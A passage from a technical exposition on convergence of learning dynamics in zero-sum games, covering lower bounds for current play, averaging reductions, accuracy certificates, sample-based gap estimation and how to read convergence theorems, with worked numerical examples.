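| Row 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The maximiser's only equilibrium strategy plays each column with probability 1/2, whatever ε is. Against this strategy both rows lose 1/2 on average, so the minimiser learns nothing about ε, although its own equilibrium strategy depends on ε. It learns about ε only when the maximiser plays column 1 with probability 1/2 + d, with d ≠ 0, which adds a term −2dε to row 1's expected loss. Detecting an effect of size dε takes about 1/(dε)² rounds.

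For the gap of current play to stay below g, d must be at most of order g, and the minimiser must be able to detect any ε larger than order g. That takes about 1/g⁴ rounds, so g cannot fall faster than T^(−1/4).

A guarantee in expectation allows a smaller gap, because the maximiser may deviate by a large amount in a small share p of the rounds. These deviations add order p to the expected gap and give the minimiser pT informative rounds, enough to determine ε to within about 1/√(pT). The two errors are equal at p = T^(−1/3), which is also the lower bound for the expected gap. Rare deviations add order √p to the root-mean-square gap, so its lower bound is again T^(−1/4).

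The theorem assumes that nobody observes the maximiser's drawn actions. If the minimiser could see them, it could estimate each entry of the matrix separately, and the argument would fail.

### From average play to current play

Fiegel and colleagues reach the lower bound in expectation with a reduction that uses such rare deviations. In a share p of the rounds, both players advance a learner whose average play converges. In all other rounds, they play its latest average. The reduction works with any learner that has a guarantee for its average at every round, and the players need only payoffs as feedback. They must advance the learner in the same rounds, since it would otherwise receive payoffs against the wrong strategy, so they share one random number before the start. The method still computes averages, so it does not help with neural networks.

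In the reduction of Cai and colleagues, which needs no shared random number, each player runs a learner in private and plays the running average of the learner's choices. The minimiser therefore receives the gradient at the maximiser's average, (y₁ + … + yₜ)/t. If the game is linear in each player's strategy, the minimiser can multiply this gradient by t and subtract the gradients it recovered earlier to get the gradient at yₜ, the maximiser's latest private choice. In the running example, if the maximiser's learner chooses 0.5 and then 0.55, the maximiser plays 0.5 and then 0.525, and the minimiser recovers 2 × 0.525 − 0.5 = 0.55.

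The private learners therefore run as they would if their choices were played, and the new method's current play equals the old method's average play. With optimistic Hedge and 100 actions per player, the earlier bound of 9.7/T now holds for current play at every round. The argument assumes linearity, exact gradients and an opponent who uses the same reduction from the start. To guard against opponents who don't, a player can track its regret and switch to a standard learner once the regret exceeds a multiple of log T.

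Noise is a serious problem here because the recovery multiplies the error in the latest gradient by t, so the players have to hold their strategies fixed for a whole phase and average what they observe. Let Δₜ be the error of that average in phase t, and let K be the number of phases. Summation by parts splits the noise term into KΔ_K times the distance between the comparator and the learner's last private choice, and a sum of the errors tΔₜ times the learner's movement between phases. The negative movement terms of an optimistic learner absorb this sum up to a term of order Σ (t‖Δₜ‖)². Since the comparator is multiplied only by the error of the last phase, the bound holds for every comparator without an auxiliary sequence.

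If Δₜ is of order t^(−3/2), this term grows like ln K, and the gap in phase K is of order (ln K)/K. When gradients are noisy with bounded variance, reaching this Δₜ takes about t³ rounds in phase t. K phases then last about K⁴ rounds, which gives a rate of T^(−1/4). Players who see only payoffs must also explore, so in phase t they play uniformly at random with probability 1/t. With n actions, some may come up only once in nt rounds, so phase t needs about t⁴ rounds when n is fixed. This gives the T^(−1/5) rate of Cai and colleagues.

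### Exact payoffs over convex sets

Maiti and colleagues adapt the phases to bilinear games in which each player chooses from any closed and bounded convex set. In phase t, a player chooses its running average x̄ₜ in half the rounds and (1 − λ)x̄ₜ + λz in the other half, where λ = 1/t² and z is drawn at random from a small fixed set. To isolate the payoff at z, the player subtracts 1 − λ times a payoff at x̄ₜ from a payoff at (1 − λ)x̄ₜ + λz, then divides by λ.

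The observed payoffs vary only because the opponent is also exploring, and this variation is proportional to λ. Dividing by λ therefore leaves an error of constant size, so phases of about t³ rounds suffice. If the observations were noisy, the division would multiply the noise by t² and ruin the estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap at every round k is of order (n³ + m³)·k^(−1/4), up to logarithms in k and 1/δ, where n and m are the dimensions of the two sets. The players do not communicate and need not know each other's sets.

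The previous result in this setting had a rate of T^(−1/6) and was only pointwise, since it bounded the gap of the expected strategies. The new method does not carry over to payoffs of drawn actions, because their noise does not shrink with λ. The lower bound of Fiegel and colleagues applies to drawn actions, and Maiti and colleagues leave the best rate for exact payoffs open.

### Seeing the opponent's actions

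When both players see both actions, they can estimate every entry of the matrix, but they must still explore without playing badly. Mixing the best strategy so far with uniform play achieves a rate of only T^(−1/4). Discarding pairs of actions that look bad can also fail, because estimating one pair's gap may require playing another pair with a large gap.

The algorithm of Hait and colleagues works in phases of doubling length. At the start of each phase, both players solve the estimated game with a log barrier added, then play the resulting strategies until the next phase. The barrier gives every action some probability, and the less a player uses an action, the less that player could gain in the estimated game by switching to it. This compensates for the larger estimation error for rarely used actions. With d actions per player, the gap is of order d²·√(ln(d ln t/δ)/t) at every round t,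 with probability at least 1 − δ.

In two security games with 61 × 21 and 39 × 35 actions, the algorithm had a smaller gap over ten million rounds than five alternatives, four of which did not use the opponent's actions. Hait and colleagues suspect that the factor d² is too large, since the best known lower bound is of order √(d/t).

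## Checking a finished run and a claimed theorem

The bounds so far apply to runs that have not happened yet, so they must allow for the worst case. After a run, one can often compute the gap of the pair it produced, and this gap is usually much smaller than the bound.

### Computing the gap

In a matrix game with loss matrix M, some single row or column is always a best response. The gap of average play is therefore

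gap(x̄, ȳ) = largest entry of Mᵀx̄ − smallest entry of Mȳ.

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the minimiser loses 1 for a defeat, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a win. In the order rock, paper, scissors, let the minimiser's average strategy be x̄ = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the maximiser's be ȳ = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Then Mᵀx̄ = (0.50, 0.55, 0.45) and Mȳ = (0.45, 0.55, 0.50). The maximiser's best response to x̄ is paper, which yields 0.55, and the minimiser's best response to ȳ is rock, which loses 0.45, so the gap is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

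The gap is never negative, so a negative result points to a bug, such as a transposed matrix or probabilities that do not sum to one. If the matrix is large, the program can compute the gap only after rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which takes 14 checks in 10,000 rounds.

In a general game, finding the best responses means solving two convex optimisation problems, maximising f(x̄, v) over v and minimising f(u, ȳ) over u. A numerical solver returns only nearly optimal points. The payoff at its v is at most the true maximum, and the payoff at its u is at least the true minimum, so their difference can understate the gap. A guaranteed upper bound on the gap requires an upper bound on the maximum and a lower bound on the minimum.

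*Accuracy Certificates for Computational Problems with Convex Structure* (Nemirovski, Onn and Rothblum, 2010) obtains such bounds from gradients the solver has already computed. A convex function lies on or above each of its tangents, and therefore on or above any weighted average of them. That average is linear, so its minimum is easy to find on a simple set. Suppose f(u, ȳ) = (u − 0.3)² on [−1, 1] and the solver has tried u = 0.5 and u = 0.2. The tangents there are 0.4u − 0.16 and −0.2u + 0.05. With weights 1/3 and 2/3, the slopes cancel and the average is the constant −0.02. The minimum of f therefore lies between −0.02 and the best value found, 0.01.

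The same paper gives a reason to certify the gap rather than the distance to the solution. It shows that for a family of smooth convex functions on a disc of radius 1, no algorithm can always stop after finitely many queries with a point within 1/4 of a minimiser, even if each query reveals every derivative. Yet reaching a payoff within ε of the minimum takes only on the order of ln(1/ε) queries.

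### A certificate from the recorded gradients

With exact gradients, the players' own records already bound the gap. Nemirovski (2012), in *Mirror Descent Algorithms for Large-Scale Deterministic and Stochastic Convex Optimization*, uses the largest linearised regret, which for equal weights is

C is the sum of the two players' linearized regrets over T rounds, divided by T:

C = (1/T)·[Σ ⟨gₜ, xₜ⟩ − min over u of ⟨Σ gₜ, u⟩ + max over v of ⟨Σ hₜ, v⟩ − Σ ⟨hₜ, yₜ⟩].

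Since linearised regrets are at least as large as true regrets, the regret-to-gap inequality gives gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ C. To compute the certificate C, the program only has to store the sum of each player's gradients and a running total of the inner products. The minimum of ⟨Σ gₜ, u⟩ over u is the smallest entry of Σ gₜ on a simplex, and −r‖Σ gₜ‖ on a ball of radius r around the origin. The calculation uses no step size, Lipschitz constant or regret theorem, so the certificate remains valid even if the learner is badly tuned.

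If the payoff is linear in each argument, C equals the gap. In the running example's 250-round run, the certificate is therefore 0.03, while the regret bound guarantees only 0.23. If the payoff is curved, C can be much larger than the gap. For f(x,y) = x²/2 − y²/2 on the square, when the minimiser always plays 0.1 and the maximiser always plays 0, the gap is 0.005 but C is 0.11, so a large certificate does not prove that average play is poor.

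Any non-negative weights on the rounds that sum to one, equal or not, give a valid certificate for the corresponding weighted average. A user can therefore compare several averages after the run and keep the one with the smallest certificate. With exact gradients this selection is safe, because each certificate is a proven bound for its own average.

A certificate can still bound the gap when the gradients have small systematic errors. *Accuracy Certificates for Convex Minimization with Inexact Oracle* (2023) extends certificates for ordinary minimisation to δ-subgradients, whose tangents may rise above the function by at most δ. Here δ is an accuracy, not a failure probability. If both players' gradients have this property, the gap is at most C + 2δ.

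### What noise does to the certificate

Random errors are harder to handle because there is no such limit on how far they can push the certificate below the gap. Suppose in the running example the minimiser plays 0 and the maximiser plays 0.1 for 100 rounds, and the minimiser's gradients have errors of ±1. If the errors add up to −10, the recorded gradients average to zero and the certificate is 0, although the gap is 0.1. The errors add up to −10 or less in about 18 per cent of runs. The recorded certificate can even be negative, which is impossible with exact gradients.

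The missing part is the noise term from the earlier proofs, maximised over all comparators. Nemirovski's bound on the expected certificate under noise applies to the certificate for the true gradients, which the players never see. To use the certificate computed from the recorded gradients, a user has to add a bound on the noise term. With independent errors of ±1 for both players, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, that bound is 0.106. A recorded certificate of 0.01 therefore guarantees a gap of at most 0.116 with 99 per cent confidence. The theoretical bound, which doesn't use the recorded gradients, is 0.146. The certificate replaces only the learner's share of the theoretical bound, and most of that bound comes from noise.

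Noisy records are more useful for ordinary minimisation. *Validation Analysis of Robust Stochastic Approximation Method* shows that a program running noisy mirror descent can also compute statistical lower and upper bounds on the optimal value with little extra work. For a certain class of problems, these bounds are about as good as those from minimising a sample average and take considerably less computation. The minimiser is fixed before the noise is drawn, so the errors cancel in expectation. In a game, the same argument gives bounds on the value of the game, but not on the payoffs of the best responses to x̄ and ȳ.

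Sampled play in a matrix game avoids the problem if the players average the actions they drew, because the certificate then equals the gap of the action frequencies. Juditsky, Kılınç Karzan and Nemirovski also consider a variant that redraws both actions until the noise term for that round is zero or negative. Its bound on the gap holds on every run, but the number of draws is random, and they cannot bound it even on average. In their experiments, this variant performed far better than the basic one.

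### Measuring the gap from samples

When the payoffs can't be computed exactly, for example because each one is an average over many simulations, the user can fix x̄ and ȳ and test every action against them. The user tests a row by drawing columns from ȳ, simulating the payoffs and averaging them, and tests a column against x̄ in the same way. The estimated gap is the largest column average minus the smallest row average.

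This estimate is biased upwards. Suppose each player has 100 actions, every action earns 1/2 on average, and each simulated payoff is 0 or 1. An average over 10,000 samples then has a standard deviation of 0.005. The largest of 100 such averages is typically about 2.5 standard deviations too high and the smallest about 2.5 too low, so the estimated gap is about 0.025 although the true gap is zero. The maximum selects an action whose average is too high by chance, just as the best response in a noisy run can select a comparator that looks better because of the noise.

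Despite the bias, the estimate can be too low, so it is not a safe upper bound. If one column is far better than the rest, the maximum is that column's average, which is too low about half the time. A confidence interval has to allow for errors in both directions.

Hoeffding's inequality supplies one. The average of n independent payoffs in [0, 1] is off by more than r in a given direction with probability at most exp(−2nr²). For K actions and two directions, a union bound gives

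r = √(ln(2K/δ)/(2n)).

With K = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, r is about 0.022. With 99 per cent confidence, all 100 averages on one side are within 0.022 of their true values, so their maximum or minimum is within 0.022 of the true one.

To bound the gap from above, we only need to allow for column averages that are too low and row averages that are too high. There are again 200 possible errors, so with 99 per cent confidence the gap is at most the estimate plus 0.045. A two-sided 99 per cent interval has to cover 400 errors and is only slightly wider, at ±0.046. Reducing the margin of the upper bound to 0.01 takes about 200,000 samples per action, or 40 million in total.

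These samples must be new, because the players have adapted to the noise in the samples they learned from, and testing on those can make the gap look too small. For example, if the errors in a fixed sample turn the payoff xy into xy + 0.05x, players who solve the sampled game exactly end at (0, −0.05). The gap at that point is zero on the old sample and 0.05 in the true game.

A second round of sampling can also remove the upward bias. The user picks the best-looking row and column from the first test and samples only those two again. Each new average is unbiased for the action it tests, and no action can beat the true best response, so on average the new difference does not overstate the gap. With another 10,000 samples for each of the two actions, the gap is at least this difference minus 0.033, with 99 per cent confidence.

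A continuous action set contains infinitely many actions to test. When the payoff is linear, the user can estimate its gradient and bound the largest error over the whole set. Maiti and colleagues do this by sampling n well-chosen points of an n-dimensional set. After N samples, their bound is of order n^(3/2)/√N, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Testing a bound by experiment

A measured gap can also show that a theorem is wrong, or that it was applied where its conditions fail. If a bound holds with probability 99 per cent, the probability of five or more violations in 100 independent runs is only about 0.3 per cent. Seeing no violations is much weaker evidence that the theorem is correct, because a loose constant can hide a mistake in the proof, as the pointwise use of Azuma–Hoeffding showed. Checking a theorem also requires reading its statement.

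### Reading a theorem clause by clause

The theorem of Juditsky and colleagues for mirror-prox with noisy gradients is a good one to practise on. In its high-probability form, it gives a bound B on the expected gap and then states that, for every Λ > 0,

P( gap > B + 3.5ΛΩσ/√T ) ≤ exp(−Λ²/3) + exp(−ΛT).

**Which gap does the theorem bound?** The main formulas bound an error measure for variational inequalities, but the theorem's last sentence extends them to the duality gap, with the maximum taken over the entire decision set. A formula that contains x⋆ and y⋆ instead of a maximum is a warning sign. For example, Theorem 3.1 of Neu and Okolo bounds the expected value of f(x̄, y⋆) − f(x⋆, ȳ), which can be zero far from equilibrium.

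**May the comparator depend on the noise?** Here it may, because the maximum is part of the random quantity inside the probability. If the maximum is outside an expectation or a probability, the guarantee is pointwise, so it covers only comparators fixed independently of the noise. A proof needs checking if it averages over the noise for a fixed comparator and later inserts the best response. *Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Stochastic Optimization* (2022) describes this obstacle in its own analysis. The best response depends on the random batch of data that the proof has already averaged over, so the paper bounds only the maximum of the expected gap. It notes that this does not necessarily bound the error in the original minimisation problem.

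**Is the noise unbiased given the past?** The theorem assumes that the random draws are independent of each other and of the players' queries, and it allows a bounded bias. In a run, bias shows up as a gap that stops falling no matter how many rounds or samples you add.

One way to look for the cause is to compute the exact gradient in some rounds and average the product of the gradient's error and the player's current choice. For a valid noise source, this average should be close to zero. Averaging the errors alone can miss a problem. When alternating players share one random draw, as in the earlier example, the maximiser's error has mean −ηyₜ, which changes sign as play circles the equilibrium and can average out. The product of this mean and yₜ is −ηyₜ², which is never positive, so it can't cancel across rounds.

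**Are the sets bounded?** The theorem requires a compact set, and Ω measures its size. If an algorithm has no projection, its theorem may restrict the comparators instead, and the order notation may omit the size of that restriction. In the comparison tables of Alacaoglu and colleagues (2022), the notation omits the largest value of ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² over the comparison set, so doubling the set's radius multiplies the bound by four. If the user imposed the limits, as with Lagrange multipliers, a multiplier that stays at its limit suggests that the limit is too low.

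T is fixed in advance, and the recommended step size depends on it, so the bound does not cover a run that someone stops when the results look good. A bound that holds for all rounds at once has "for every round" inside the probability statement. The 2026 theorem of Maiti and colleagues has this form, but their algorithm uses δ to set the length of its phases, so the user must choose δ before the run. In the theorem of Juditsky and colleagues, Λ does not affect the algorithm, so the user can choose the confidence level afterwards.

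**Does the theorem cover average or current play?** The theorem covers the average of the trial points. It does not cover a program that returns the last pair or averages the points reached by the real steps. Plotting the gap of the trial-point average beside the gap of current play can reveal the first mistake, because the gap of current play may oscillate while the gap of the average falls.

**How does it depend on δ and the dimension?** The extra error grows like √(ln(1/δ)) if the noise has light tails. A bound with this dependence is suspect if it allows heavy-tailed noise and the method doesn't use clipping or a similar device. The light-tail condition can be tested by counting large gradient errors. In 100,000 draws, it allows only about 34 errors longer than 3σ. Several hundred mean that the assumed σ is too small or the tails are too heavy.

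The dimension does not appear explicitly in the formula, but it can enter through Ω and σ. On a simplex with 10,000 actions, Ω is only 4.3. On the box [−1, 1]ⁿ with n = 10,000, Ω is 100 in Euclidean geometry, and Nemirovski's tutorial shows that no distance function matched to the box's own norm gives less than √n. The noise level σ also depends on the norm. Independent errors of ±0.1 in 10,000 coordinates give σ = 0.1 in the max norm and σ = 10 in the Euclidean norm.

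Substituting numbers into a bound often shows whether it is useful. Maiti and colleagues give a bound of (n³ + m³)·k^(−1/4), ignoring constants and logarithms, for games where the gap is at most 2. With ten dimensions per player, this bound falls below 2 only after 10¹² rounds.
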